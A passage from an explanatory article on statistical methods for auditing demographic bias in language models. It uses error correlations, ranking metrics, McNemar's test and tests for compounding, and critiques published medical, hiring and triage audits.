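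1. Shuffle each label's column of right and wrong answers separately, which keeps the error rates but breaks any link between the columns.
2. Calculate phi for all 190 pairs and record the largest absolute value.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Count a real phi as significant only if it exceeds at least 95% of the recorded values.

*Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates* (2016) avoids a *p*-value of zero by adding one to both the number of shuffles that reach the real value and the total number of shuffles.

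Suppose all 20 labels have an error rate of 20% on 100 questions. Each pair would then have 4 joint errors by chance, on average. For a single pair chosen in advance, 8 joint errors would be significant, because unrelated errors produce that many only about 2% of the time. Among 190 pairs, though, three or four would reach 8 by chance. With max correction, a pair needs 11 joint errors, or a phi of about 0.44, so the original example would pass with 12.

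Max correction is generally less strict than Bonferroni, as *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* (2019) shows. The gain is small here because the 190 values are almost unrelated once the columns have been shuffled separately. The main advantage is that the test doesn't rely on a normal approximation, which works badly when errors are rare. But labels with very few errors can distort the threshold for all the others. For example, two labels with two errors each need only one joint error to reach a phi of 0.49. The auditor can prevent this by converting each phi to a *p*-value before looking for the most extreme one.

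Passing this test means only that the errors are not independent. Shuffling each column treats all questions as equally hard, and differences in difficulty could put every pair over the threshold. To find out whether one pair stands out from the rest, the auditor can instead shuffle the 20 results within each question. A question the model missed under 15 labels will still have 15 wrong answers, but under a random set of labels. The auditor then compares the gap between the highest phi and the average phi with the same gap in each shuffled dataset. This version assumes the labels are interchangeable, so a label with an unusually high error rate could also produce a significant result.

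## How is the comparison made for rankings?

Some tasks call for an ordered list instead of a single answer. In one test by Ji and colleagues, a model reads a patient note and ranks clinical trials from most to least suitable. The auditor compares the lists produced for versions of the note with different demographic labels. Where a trial's eligibility rules depended on a detail such as sex, Ji and colleagues left that detail unchanged, because changing it could change the correct list.

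The notes and trials come from three public collections. *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same collections and describes their grades. In the smallest, which has 58 patients, each trial is graded for each patient as eligible, worth considering after further checks, or irrelevant.

### Scoring one list

*NDCG@10* (normalized discounted cumulative gain at rank 10) compares the first ten trials on a list with the best possible first ten. A suitable trial counts for more the nearer it is to the top.

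Suppose the base version of a note produces the order A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I, J. Trials A, B and C are eligible and worth 2 points each, D and E are worth considering and earn 1 point each, and every other trial earns nothing. The auditor then calculates the score in three steps:

1. Divide each trial's points by the base-2 logarithm of its position plus one. The divisor is 1 in first place, 1.58 in second, 2 in third and 3.46 in tenth.
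2. Add the results: 2 ÷ 1 + 2 ÷ 1.58 + 2 ÷ 2 + 1 ÷ 2.32 + 1 ÷ 2.58 = 5.08.
3. Divide by the total for the best possible order. This list is already in that order, so its NDCG@10 is 1.

If a label moves trial A from first place to tenth and the others move up one, the total falls to 4.77 and the score to 0.94. Reversing the whole list still gives a score of 0.49, because all five suitable trials remain in the top ten. Some researchers use a variant of the formula that gives eligible trials 3 points instead of 2, so scores from two studies are comparable only if both use the same formula.

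An average NDCG@10 has the same limitation as an error rate. For example, GPT-4 averaged 71.0% for both white and Native American patients, but this doesn't show whether it did badly on the same notes for both groups.

### What counts as a wrong order?

Ji and colleagues apply their three-value score to rankings to compare labels note by note. A score of +1 now means the same "wrong rerank order" instead of the same wrong answer. But they don't define a right order, and the result depends heavily on how it is defined.

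Suppose the "Black" version of the note only swaps trials I and J, in ninth and tenth place, while the "low-income" version reverses the entire list. Three plausible definitions give three different results:

| A list is right if... | "Black" list | "Low-income" list | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| it has exactly the base order | Wrong | Wrong | +1 or undefined |
| no trial is above a more suitable one | Right | Wrong | −1 |
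| it has the same ten trials as the base list | Right | Right | 0 |

Under the first definition, swapping two irrelevant trials at the bottom is just as wrong as reversing the list. The score is +1 if any two wrong orders count as the same. If wrong orders have to match exactly, the rule gives no value for this pair, and such pairs could be common because ten trials have 3,628,800 possible orders.

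The second definition has the opposite problem, since a patient can have an enormous number of right lists. In the two larger collections, Jin and colleagues count an average of 74 and 79 eligible trials per patient, and a list of any ten of them, in any order, would have a perfect NDCG@10. Two labels could therefore produce lists with no trial in common and still score 0.

The score doesn't measure only how closely the model's outputs for two labels align, because two identical lists score 0 if they are right and +1 if they are wrong. Ji and colleagues nonetheless read a high value as a sign of close alignment.

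### Measuring the distance between two lists

Several statistics distinguish a small change in ranking from a large one. *Kendall's tau* is the share of pairs of trials that kept their order minus the share that changed order. Ten trials form 45 pairs, and swapping two neighbors changes the order of only one, so tau is (44 − 1) ÷ 45 = 0.96. *Spearman's rho* is the ordinary correlation between the trials' positions in the two lists. It penalizes one long move more heavily than several short ones.

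Neither measure distinguishes a swap at the top from a swap at the bottom, although a patient is much more likely to look at the first trial than the tenth. *Rank-biased overlap* makes this distinction by averaging the share of trials that two lists have in common in the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, with less weight at each step. In the table below, each weight is 0.9 times the one before, and the lists are assumed to agree after tenth place.

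| Change to the base order | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho | Rank-biased overlap | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap 9th and 10th | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| Swap 1st and 2nd | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Move 1st to 10th | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Reverse the list | −1 | −1 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Rank-biased overlap runs from 0 to 1, so a reversed list doesn't get a negative value. Only NDCG@10 depends on how suitable the trials are. The other three measures show how much a label changes the list, but not whether it makes the list worse.

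### Do two labels move the same trials?

Two labels can each have a tau of 0.60 with the base list while moving different trials down. To find out whether they move the same ones, an auditor can subtract each trial's base position from its position under each label, then correlate the two sets of moves. Here is an example with five trials, where a positive number means that the trial moved down:

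| Trial | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Move under "Black" | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Move under "low-income" | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The correlation is 0.61, but the moves would have an average correlation of about 0.5 even if all three lists were in random order. This is because both sets of moves start from the same base list, so a trial that happens to be first on that list can only stay there or move down in either set. The 0.61 is therefore weaker evidence that the labels have similar effects than it would be if the chance level were zero.

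The auditor can avoid this by producing two base lists, either from separate runs or from two neutral wordings of the note, and measuring each label's changes in rank from a different base list. Random changes then have an expected correlation of about zero.

### Residual correlation

When models give ratings instead of a list, the auditor can correlate their *residuals*, the differences between each model's ratings and a human's. The raw ratings of any two competent models will be correlated because some résumés fit a job better than others. If the human gives a résumé a 6 and two models give it an 8 and a 7, their residuals are +2 and +1. Kim and colleagues used this method on résumé ratings and found that the residuals of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

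In an audit across groups, the two ratings would come from one model under two labels. The human rating causes the same problem as the shared base list. If the human underrates a good résumé by three points, both residuals are three points too high, and the model seems to have made the same mistake twice. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the human ratings are subjective, so part of the 0.65 may reflect the human's errors.

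Residuals can correlate perfectly despite a constant gap between groups. This would happen if a model rated every résumé exactly one point lower with a woman's name than with a man's. An auditor therefore needs to report the average gap as well.

### When groups compete for the same places

So far, each label has had its own list or rating, and a good result for one patient has not hurt another. Jin and colleagues call ranking trials for one patient "patient-to-trial" matching. The reverse, "trial-to-patient" matching, searches many candidates for patients who suit one trial. If the trial has few places, patients compete for them, and places that go to one group are no longer available to another.

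This produces negative correlations even if the model is perfectly fair. Suppose one candidate from each of *k* groups competes for a single place, and each is equally likely to get it. Record 1 for the winner and 0 for everyone else. The results always add up to 1, so their total has no variance. The variance of a total is the sum of the *k* individual variances and the *k*(*k* − 1) covariances between groups, which means that the covariances have to cancel out the variances exactly:

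*k* × variance + *k*(*k* − 1) × covariance = 0

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of −1 ÷ (*k* − 1).

| Groups | Variance of each result | Covariance between two groups | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1 |
| 3 | 2/9 | −1/9 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 4/25 | −1/25 | −0.25 |

The same formula works for positions on a shared list, because they also add up to a fixed total. If the groups are not interchangeable, some pairs can be positively correlated, but at least one pair must be negatively correlated.

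The effect shrinks as the number of groups grows. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) uses twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six demographic groups. If the twelve versions of a résumé competed for one job, a fair choice would give an average correlation of −0.09. With five groups competing, the chance level would be −0.25, so a correlation of −0.09 would be well above chance.

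### Choosing between résumés and rating them separately

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so a model with no gender preference would choose women half the time. Across 70 professions, the models chose women 56.9% of the time.

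Rozado also had the models rate each résumé separately on a scale from 1 to 10. The gap nearly disappeared. Women's ratings were only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no individual model showed a statistically significant difference. Rozado first posted these results in May 2025, so the models tested are now old.

In the head-to-head test, the correlation between men's and women's results is −1 by design, because choosing one candidate means rejecting the other. When the model rates candidates separately, both can get an 8. An auditor who saw only the head-to-head results might conclude that the model treats men and women in opposite ways, when the results are opposite because the model can choose only one candidate.

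The design doesn't force the models to choose women more often, though, so the 56.9% still needs an explanation. Rozado expected direct comparison to reveal biases that don't appear in separate ratings. The résumés were closely matched, and a slight preference may be enough to decide between two candidates who would both get an 8.

Another set of experiments shows that the correlation provides little information about bias. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for desirable outcomes, such as a promotion, and for undesirable ones, such as a layoff. The models chose women for 56.4% of the desirable outcomes and 48.7% of the undesirable ones. Because choosing one person meant rejecting the other, the correlation between men's and women's results was −1 in both cases.

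Head-to-head choices also depend on the order of the candidates. In the résumé experiments, the models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time. *Fragile preferences* reports a much stronger effect for GPT-4o-mini, which chose women in 54.8% of cases but picked the candidate in its preferred position in 92.8% of mixed-gender pairs. An auditor who always put the woman in that position would mistake most of the position effect for a gender preference.

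Two candidates still compete when a model rates them in the same prompt. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) had a GPT-5 model choose which of two patients should get a scarce resource, such as a fast-track appointment, and give each patient a priority score from 0 to 100. The chosen patient had the higher score in 95.1% of cases. The model saw both patients before scoring either, so these scores can't show how it would have rated each patient alone.

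### Why a change in rank may not change who is selected

A label can change the order of a list without affecting anyone's chances. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) treats hiring as the selection of a fixed number of candidates, where order within the selected group doesn't matter. If a clinic follows up the first three trials on the earlier list, swapping A and B doesn't change which trials it follows up, and neither does swapping I and J. Swapping C and D replaces an eligible trial with one that is only worth considering, yet Kendall's tau is 0.96 for all three swaps.

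Small average differences can also have large effects on selection. Cyberey and colleagues simulated résumé screening with ten models and candidates from eight groups defined by race and gender. The gap between two groups' average scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with the gap in how often their candidates were selected. A measure based on how often one group's candidates ranked above the other's had a correlation of 0.86. The nearly equal ratings in Rozado's experiment therefore don't guarantee that an employer who interviewed only the top few candidates would select men and women equally often.

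The number of people selected usually depends on a budget or a rule outside the model. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking Individuals*, argue that researchers should separate a model's ranking from the cutoff that turns it into decisions. They compared methods for reducing bias on a standard income dataset and found that one gave a positive decision to 0.5% of people and another to 39.3%. With such different cutoffs, researchers can learn little about the rankings by comparing who was selected.

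An auditor can apply the same cutoff under every label and record whether each trial makes the list. Moving trial A from first to tenth replaces A with D in the selection if the cutoff is three, but leaves the selection unchanged if the cutoff is ten. The auditor can then check the selected trials against the eligible ones to get a column of right and wrong decisions for each label, and compare the columns using phi or kappa.

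## What have studies measured?

Most published correlations between a model's errors for different groups come from two medical studies, by Ji and colleagues and by Aljohani and colleagues. Both use the three-value score. Neither reports phi or kappa, but their published error rates are enough to check several of their values against chance.

### Twenty labels and two medical tasks

Ji and colleagues posted their study in October 2024 as *Enhancing Equity in Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2024), and *npj Digital Medicine* published it the next year under its current title. For the ranking task, they used three collections of 58, 75 and 50 patient notes. For question answering, they used 1,387 questions from the MedQA collection and 6,149 from MedMCQA.

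The researchers first ran a program to find mentions of sex, race and social circumstances in the questions. They worked with medical experts to remove questions whose subject was sex or race, then made a version of each remaining question for each demographic label. About 72% of the MedQA questions and 99% of the MedMCQA questions did not originally mention race, so in most cases the researchers added a racial label rather than replacing one.

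The 20 labels cover race, sex and circumstances such as low income, unemployment, disability and homelessness. Some overlap. For example, "Black" and "African American" are separate labels, as are "Native American" and "Indigenous". Ji and colleagues don't discuss these pairs, but they would make a good point of comparison, because a model that responds to the meaning of a label should treat near-synonyms alike.

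They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which newer models have since replaced. They also tested two smaller open models with and without EquityGuard, their training method for making answers depend less on the label. EquityGuard reduced the average error rate of one, Llama 3 8B, from 21.2% to 19.8%.

The correlations appear in two heatmaps, one for each task. The study doesn't specify which model's answers the heatmaps show, or whether they combine several models. These are the values that Ji and colleagues discuss:

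| Task | Labels | Value | Ji and colleagues' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking trials | Black, Pacific Islander | 0.5 | The model's decisions are consistently similar for the two groups |
| Ranking trials | Unemployed, low-income | 0.25 | Socioeconomic inequities strongly influence the rankings |
| Ranking trials | Low-income, Black | 0.25 | Economic and racial inequities are shared |
| Ranking trials | Unemployed, mixed-race | 0.2 | The two inequities are less connected |
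| Ranking trials | Hispanic, low-income | −0.26 | The model treats the two groups differently |
| Answering questions | Unemployed, disabled | Above 0.17 | Social inequities align with racial ones |
| Answering questions | Low-income, every other label | Negative | The model treats low income as a distinct factor |

They call the strong correlations in the ranking task "compounded inequity patterns", although every patient in these comparisons has only one of the two labels.

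The data don't support some of the interpretations. Neither "unemployed" nor "disabled" is a racial label, so a correlation between them can't show that social inequities align with racial ones. The difference between 0.25 and 0.2 is also too small to interpret, because even with all 183 notes combined, sampling error alone could move a value of 0.25 by about 0.1 in either direction.

### What a score of 0.5 requires

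If the score is an average over notes, it equals the share of notes with the same wrong order under both labels minus the share that are discordant. A score of 0.5 for "Black" and "Pacific Islander" therefore means that the model produced the same wrong order for at least half of the 183 notes, or 92. If 10% of the notes were discordant, the share with the same wrong order would have to be 60%.

If the ranking was wrong for the Black patient on exactly half of the notes, it must have been wrong for the low-income patient on at least 37.5% of them for "low-income" and "Black" to reach 0.25. At that minimum, every wrong order for the low-income patient would have to match the one for the Black patient, leaving 12.5% of the notes discordant (0.375 − 0.125 = 0.25). The minimum is higher if the ranking was wrong more often for the Black patient.

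With error rates this high, the score of −0.26 for "Hispanic" and "low-income" is hard to interpret as evidence that the model treats the two labels differently. If the model ranked half of the notes wrongly under each label and the errors were unrelated, the score would be −0.25 if all wrong orders counted as the same, so −0.26 would be about what chance would produce. If instead no two wrong orders matched and such pairs counted as zero, the score would be −0.5, and −0.26 would be far above chance. At still higher error rates, −0.26 could be below chance. Ji and colleagues don't report how often the rankings were wrong, so we can't tell whether −0.26 is above, below or at chance.

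The study's other ranking results are inconclusive because the text and the tables disagree. GPT-4's NDCG@10 is 0.85 for white patients and 0.55 for Pacific Islanders in the text, but 0.710 for both in the results table. If the table is right, the study's highest correlation is between two groups for which GPT-4 didn't perform badly, Black patients (0.732) and Pacific Islanders (0.710). It scored 0.714 when the note had no label. The model may have made the same mistakes for both groups, but it would have made about as many for any patient.

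### Why low income is always negative

For question answering, Ji and colleagues do give error rates, and these determine the highest score that each pair of labels could reach, which is twice the lower error rate minus the higher one. The model reaches that score if, on every question it missed under the label with fewer errors, it gives the same wrong answer under both labels.

GPT-4's error rates were 18.5% for unemployed patients and 32.2% for disabled ones. At those rates, the earlier limit on the score is about 0.05, but the reported value is above 0.17. Dividing by the number of questions missed under at least one label, instead of by all questions, would raise the maximum only to 0.15. Sampling error can't explain the gap either, because there are thousands of questions. If the value is an ordinary average for another model with a 25% error rate under both labels, then 89% of the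 questions that model missed for one patient were also missed for the other.

GPT-4's low error rate on questions about low-income patients limits that label's scores. It missed 12.6% of these questions, compared with 17.3% of those about patients with no label. A pair can't have a positive score if one error rate is more than twice the other, so any label with an error rate above 25.2% must have a negative score with "low-income". This applies to both "homeless" and "disabled". The score for "disabled" can't be higher than −0.07, even if every question GPT-4 missed for the low-income patient was also missed for the disabled patient.

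Scores with the other labels could in principle be positive, but only slightly. GPT-4's error rate for Black patients was 18.4%, so the highest possible score with "low-income" is 0.07, and unrelated errors would give −0.24. To get above zero, GPT-4 would have to miss, for the Black patient, at least 82% of the questions that it missed for the low-income patient. At 82%, phi would be about 0.62. One would therefore expect a whole row of negative values from a label with an unusual error rate, even if its errors overlapped heavily with those of the other labels.

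Ji and colleagues suggest that income may be less relevant to clinical questions, so the model gives it less weight. That would lead to the opposite result. If the words "low-income" had no effect on GPT-4, its answers would be the same as with no label, and its error rate would be 17.3%. If neither of two labels had any effect, the model would make identical errors with both, and the pair would score about +0.17, close to the highest score possible for a pair with ordinary error rates.

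These calculations apply only if the heatmap shows GPT-4's answers. For Claude and Gemini, Ji and colleagues report error rates of up to 31% for low-income patients. A rate that high would also lower the scores in the row, because an unusually high error rate limits a label's scores in the same way as an unusually low one. For example, the maximum score between a label with a 31% error rate and one with a 20% error rate would be 0.09.

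### Emergency triage

Aljohani and colleagues adopted the score to audit ten open models. They added one phrase at a time to each of the 352 children's cases. The 39 phrases covered 18 variables, from race and insurance to emergency department crowding. Race had five values and the other variables had two each, such as stable housing and homelessness.

Aljohani and colleagues instructed the models to judge urgency from the clinical facts and to ignore details such as race, insurance and housing. They also turned off random sampling, so that any change in the answer would come from the added phrase. They ran each case five times to check that the models repeated their answers. One model gave the same answer all five times in fewer than 4% of cases, and they excluded it from the bias analyses.

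Unlike Ji and colleagues' score, their version in effect counts an answer as wrong when it differs from the model's own answer to the base version. If a model misjudges a case in the same way with no label and with both labels, Ji and colleagues' rule gives +1 and this one gives 0, so a case that is simply hard doesn't count as a shared failure. But every phrase is compared with the same base answer, so if that answer is unusual, many phrases will seem to have changed it together.

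Aljohani and colleagues averaged the scores for each pair of phrases over the 352 cases, then averaged those results to get one value for each pair of variables. The second step loses information. For example, the value for housing and insurance combines results for homeless and stably housed patients, and for insured and uninsured ones.

Aljohani and colleagues report this analysis for Qwen2.5-7B and for the version they trained further on about 117,000 triage cases. For the original model, the values for pairs of variables ranged from −0.228 to 0.037, with a mean absolute value of 0.085. For the trained version, the values ranged from −0.085 to 0.025, with a mean absolute value of 0.037. The researchers conclude that the extra training weakened the link between the variables' effects, and they take the small values as a sign that few biased outcomes occur together.

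Neither conclusion follows, because the chance level of this score isn't zero. Aljohani and colleagues published how often each phrase changed each model's answers, so the chance level can be calculated. The ranges below depend on how many shared changes led to the same answer and assume that two different changes count as zero.

| Model | Pair | Reported | If changes were unrelated | Highest possible |
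|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Arrival mode, substance use | −0.228 | −0.32 to −0.38 | 0.10 |
| Original | Safety concerns at home, established primary care | −0.429 | −0.34 to −0.41 | 0.05 |
| Trained | Crowding, urban or rural location | −0.085 | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Trained | Arrival mode, arrival time | 0.025 | −0.17 to −0.18 | 0.06 |

The lowest value for any pair of variables in the original model, −0.228, is still above chance, meaning that the two variables tended to change the answer in the same cases. The trained model's highest value, 0.025, requires a great deal of overlap even though it is close to zero. On average, both phrases must have changed the answer in at least 7.5% of cases, compared with about 1% if the changes were unrelated. That is a phi correlation of around 0.7.

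The comparison between the two models has the same problem. The average phrase changed about 20% of the original model's answers and 6% of the trained model's. At those rates, unrelated changes would give scores of roughly −0.28 and −0.11, so the trained model's scores would be closer to zero even if its changes were no less related to one another. Converting the reported averages to phi gives at least about 0.4 for both models. The trained model is clearly more stable, and it doesn't just ignore what is added to a case, since it chose a more urgent level every time Aljohani and colleagues added that the child was actively having a seizure. But the scores don't show that its remaining changes are any less related.

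In the second row of the table, by contrast, the score is below chance. Concerns about safety at home changed 122 of the original model's answers, and having an established primary care doctor changed 70. If these changes were unrelated, they would coincide in about 24 cases, but the reported score implies between 14 and 20. The direction of the changes may explain this. The safety concerns made 116 cases more urgent, whereas the doctor made 63 less urgent. A case on the border of a more urgent level is probably not also on the border of a less urgent one, so the two phrases tend to move different cases. This is the clearest example in either study of a negative score that reflects opposed effects.

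The strongest values that Aljohani and colleagues single out concern how the patient arrived, how busy the hospital was and whether the child was safe at home. None of the values they single out involves race or language. They acknowledge that real medical notes are less blunt about such details than their added phrases, and that future audits should test combinations of variables.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) measures how far a demographic cue, such as a name, moves a model's answer from the one it gives with no cue, then correlates the shifts from different cues across prompts. The correlation was about 0.99 when the cues were names from two different sources, but fell to 0.62 when they were different kinds of cue. An auditor who signals race with a name and poverty with a description could therefore find a low correlation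 partly because the cues take different forms.

### Correlations between types of bias over time

Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data*, measured how different types of bias correlated over time in a series of small language models updated every three months with new Twitter posts. For each model from March 2020 to September 2022, they calculated how often it assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching anti-stereotyped one, where 50% is neutral. They scored nine types of bias separately. Bias on race or skin color had a correlation of 0.73 with gender bias and −0.81 with bias on sexual orientation.

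Each point in these correlations is one model, with its answers on each type of bias reduced to a single percentage. A correlation of 0.73 means that models with higher scores for race also tended to have higher scores for gender. It doesn't show whether any model failed on the same items for two groups, which can't be tested here because the sentences about race and gender are different.

There are also only 11 quarterly models, compared with hundreds or thousands of items in an audit. Nine types of bias make 36 pairs, so after a Bonferroni correction, a correlation would have to be above about 0.83 or below about -0.83 to be significant. Neither of the two correlations is that strong. Even this threshold is too lenient, because each model is an update of an earlier one, and any two scores that drift slowly over the same period will tend to be correlated.

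The result also depends on the test. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second set of sentences, the correlation between race and gender was negative.

The −0.81 correlation is also misleading because the models' average scores, 38.5% for race and 62.6% for sexual orientation, are on opposite sides of the neutral 50%. If the race score rises and the sexual orientation score falls, both get closer to neutral. So despite its sign, the correlation probably means that the two biases mostly grew and shrank together.

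### A larger audit of trial screening

A more recent audit, *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model Clinical Trial Screening*, returned to clinical trials but didn't use correlations. It covers 58 real trial protocols. For each protocol, the researchers wrote 15 patient descriptions, had physicians check them, and made 34 versions of each: one with no label and 33 with labels for gender, race, income, housing, employment or sexual orientation. Nine models produced more than 5.3 million ratings.

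The models rated each patient's eligibility from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the average rating under each label with the average for the unlabelled version. They had decided to treat any difference below 0.1 as trivial. Most differences were within 0.05, and only the homelessness label made a difference larger than 0.1, lowering the average rating by 0.12.

The gaps were much larger for questions that the trial's criteria didn't settle. The homelessness label lowered adherence ratings by about 0.6 points and resource ratings by about 0.7. Both also varied with socioeconomic status more generally. The labels had smaller effects on trust ratings and almost none on ratings of risk and benefit. The researchers conclude that the models apply fixed criteria consistently but reproduce social inequities when they go beyond them.

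This doesn't contradict Ji and colleagues' ranking results. Rating patients one at a time is a different task from ordering a list of trials, and an average near zero could hide many changes in opposite directions. But the audit shows which groups the models rated lower and by how much, which a three-value score does not. It could also have produced item-level correlations, since every description appears in all 34 versions. An auditor with those ratings could test whether the descriptions whose ratings fall most when the patient is homeless are also the ones whose ratings fall most when the patient is unemployed.

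## What do positive and negative values say about shared, opposed or compounded treatment?

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 base questions right. Adding "Black" makes it miss 10 of those 90. Adding "low-income" also makes it miss 10, and eight of the missed questions are the same. If the two labels caused errors independently, the overlap would be about one question. Phi across the 90 questions is 0.78.

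This is the strongest case for reading a positive correlation as a shared problem, because the model can answer these questions and both labels disrupt it on the same ones. If all eight questions involve a choice between a cheap drug and an expensive one, an engineer who trains the model to ignore the patient's background in such choices might correct the errors for both groups. If each label had disrupted a separate set of ten questions, the engineer would probably have to look for two faults.

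Without the base versions, the auditor can't tell these eight questions from ones that the model would miss for any patient, which also raise phi. Even with them, a positive value shows only that the two groups' errors tend to fall on the same questions, not which group fares worse or what happens to a patient with both labels.

### Which group fares worse?

The earlier model that misses 10 questions for both patients and 20 more for the low-income patient alone has a phi of 0.51. That is almost the same as in the example where both error rates were 20%, even though this model fails three times as often for the low-income patient as for the other.

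The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for this kind of gap in 1947. *McNemar's test* uses only the discordant items. If the model does equally well for both patients on average, each discordant item is equally likely to go against either one. Here all 20 go against the low-income patient. Twenty fair coins would all land the same way about twice in a million attempts, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

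| Error rate, "Black" | Error rate, "low-income" | Discordant items against each | Phi | McNemar *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 8 and 8 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 12% | 28% | 0 and 16 | 0.59 | 0.00003 |
| 10% | 30% | 0 and 20 | 0.51 | 0.000002 |

The discordant items also give the size of the gap, which in the last row is (20 − 0) ÷ 100, or 20 percentage points. An auditor should report it beside the *p*-value, because with thousands of questions even a trivial gap can be statistically significant.

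A positive correlation makes a gap easier to detect. Suppose a model has error rates of 20% and 28% for two groups on 100 questions. If the errors are nearly unrelated, with 6 joint errors, the discordant items split 14 to 22 and the *p*-value is about 0.24. With 18 joint errors, they split 2 to 10 and the *p*-value falls to 0.04. The gap is 8 points in both cases, but fewer discordant items obscure it in the second.

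An average can also hide discordant items that cancel out. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second label to test items that already had one and counted the changes in each direction. In one task, ten models judged whether a text about gender was biased, before and after the researchers added a race. Adding "White" changed Llama 3.3 70B's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by only 0.002. But the model got 21% of its previously correct judgments wrong and corrected 22% of its previous mistakes.

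McNemar's test uses counts, and these two percentages can't replace them because they have different denominators. If a model had judged 800 of 1,000 texts correctly, the same percentages would mean 168 new errors and only 44 corrections.

### Do the errors go in the same direction?

In emergency triage, a model can rate a case as more urgent than a panel of clinicians would (over-triage) or less urgent (under-triage). Over-triage ties up staff and beds, while under-triage can leave a seriously ill patient waiting. Scoring each answer only as right or wrong counts both as errors without distinguishing between them.

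Suppose the items in the earlier example, with 12 joint errors and 8 discordant items in each direction, are triage cases. Every error for the Black patient is one level too urgent, and every error for the low-income patient is one level not urgent enough. Phi is still 0.50. But if the auditor codes over-triage as +1, under-triage as −1 and a right answer as 0, the correlation between the two patients' columns is −0.50. The model errs on many of the same cases for both patients, but in opposite directions.

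The average signed error also matters, because the correlation does not measure it. That average is +0.2 levels for the Black patient and −0.2 for the low-income patient in this example. If a model rated every case one level too urgent for one patient and one level not urgent enough for the other, it would clearly be treating them in opposite ways, but the correlation would be undefined because neither column of errors would vary.

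A negative phi also does not show that a model treats two groups in opposite ways. If the model under-triages 10 of 100 cases for the Black patient and 10 different cases for the low-income patient, phi and the signed correlation are both −0.11. But the model makes the same kind of error equally often for both patients, and the auditor can see this only from the average signed error, which is −0.1 for each.

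An outcome can have a direction even when the auditor has no ground truth. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 100 invented gastroenterology clinic cases. Each case had one version with no sociodemographic label and 33 labelled versions, and the models answered four questions about each version, giving 136,000 responses. One question was whether to refer the patient for a mental health assessment.

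The odds of a referral were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients as for patients with no label, and 1.48 times as high for unemployed patients. If the models had referred 20% of the patients with no label, an odds ratio of 1.49 would mean they referred about 27% of the low-income patients. The two labels therefore moved the recommendation in the same direction and by about the same amount, which phi could not have shown. But like any comparison with unlabelled versions, the odds ratios don't show whether the extra referrals were mistakes.

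On questions about stereotypes, direction can mean whether an answer follows the stereotype. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions about people described by race and occupation, or by race and gender. When the text contained the answer, GPT-4o got 79% of the race-and-occupation questions right if the answer fitted a stereotype and 67% if it contradicted one. On the race-and-gender questions, it got 91% right if the answer fitted a stereotype and 98% if it contradicted one.

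That reversal may be a mistake in the table. For race and gender, the accuracy on questions that contradict a stereotype equals a separate bias score for all six models, and two different quantities are unlikely to match six times.

### How to test for compounding

To test for compounding, an auditor needs four versions of each item: one with no label, one with each label alone and one with both. Suppose the first three have these error rates:

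| Version | Error rate |
|---|---|
| No label | 10% |
| "Black" | 15% |
| "Low-income" | 15% |
| Both labels, if the effects add | 20% |
| Both labels, if the effects multiply | 22.5% |

The additive prediction is 10% plus 5 points for each of the two labels, or 20%. The multiplicative prediction assumes each label increases the error rate by half, which gives 10% × 1.5 × 1.5 = 22.5%. Researchers often use logistic regression, which multiplies the odds of an error instead of the error rate and would predict 21.9%.

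If the model's actual error rate for a low-income Black patient is 21%, the labels compound by the additive standard but not by either of the others. The auditor should therefore choose a standard before seeing the result. The additive standard is the natural choice if the concern is how many people the model fails, because an error rate above 20% would mean that the two labels together cause more extra errors per 100 patients than the sum of what each causes separately.

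Multiplying two penalties can predict a better outcome than adding them. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi, 2022) models hiring and admissions, with each group a candidate belongs to scaling down the candidate's perceived value. If an employer undervalues women by 20% and Black candidates by 20%, a Black woman whose true value is 100 appears to be worth 80% of 80, or 64. Subtracting 20 points twice would give 60, which is a larger penalty. For increases in error rates, multiplying gives a larger total increase than adding.

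Their main result is a proof that, under fairly general conditions, an employer can't fully undo this bias by setting a minimum number of women and a minimum number of Black candidates. The employer could meet both minimums while still passing over Black women. Setting minimums for each combination of groups can come arbitrarily close to removing the loss.

The four-version test also needs many items. With 1,000 items and unrelated errors, the margin of error on the difference between the actual and additive error rates is about ±4.4 percentage points, too wide to distinguish 22.5% from 20%. If phi is 0.8 between every pair of versions, the margin shrinks to about ±2 points, because most of the variation between items cancels out.

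### Why the correlation can't reveal the fourth error rate

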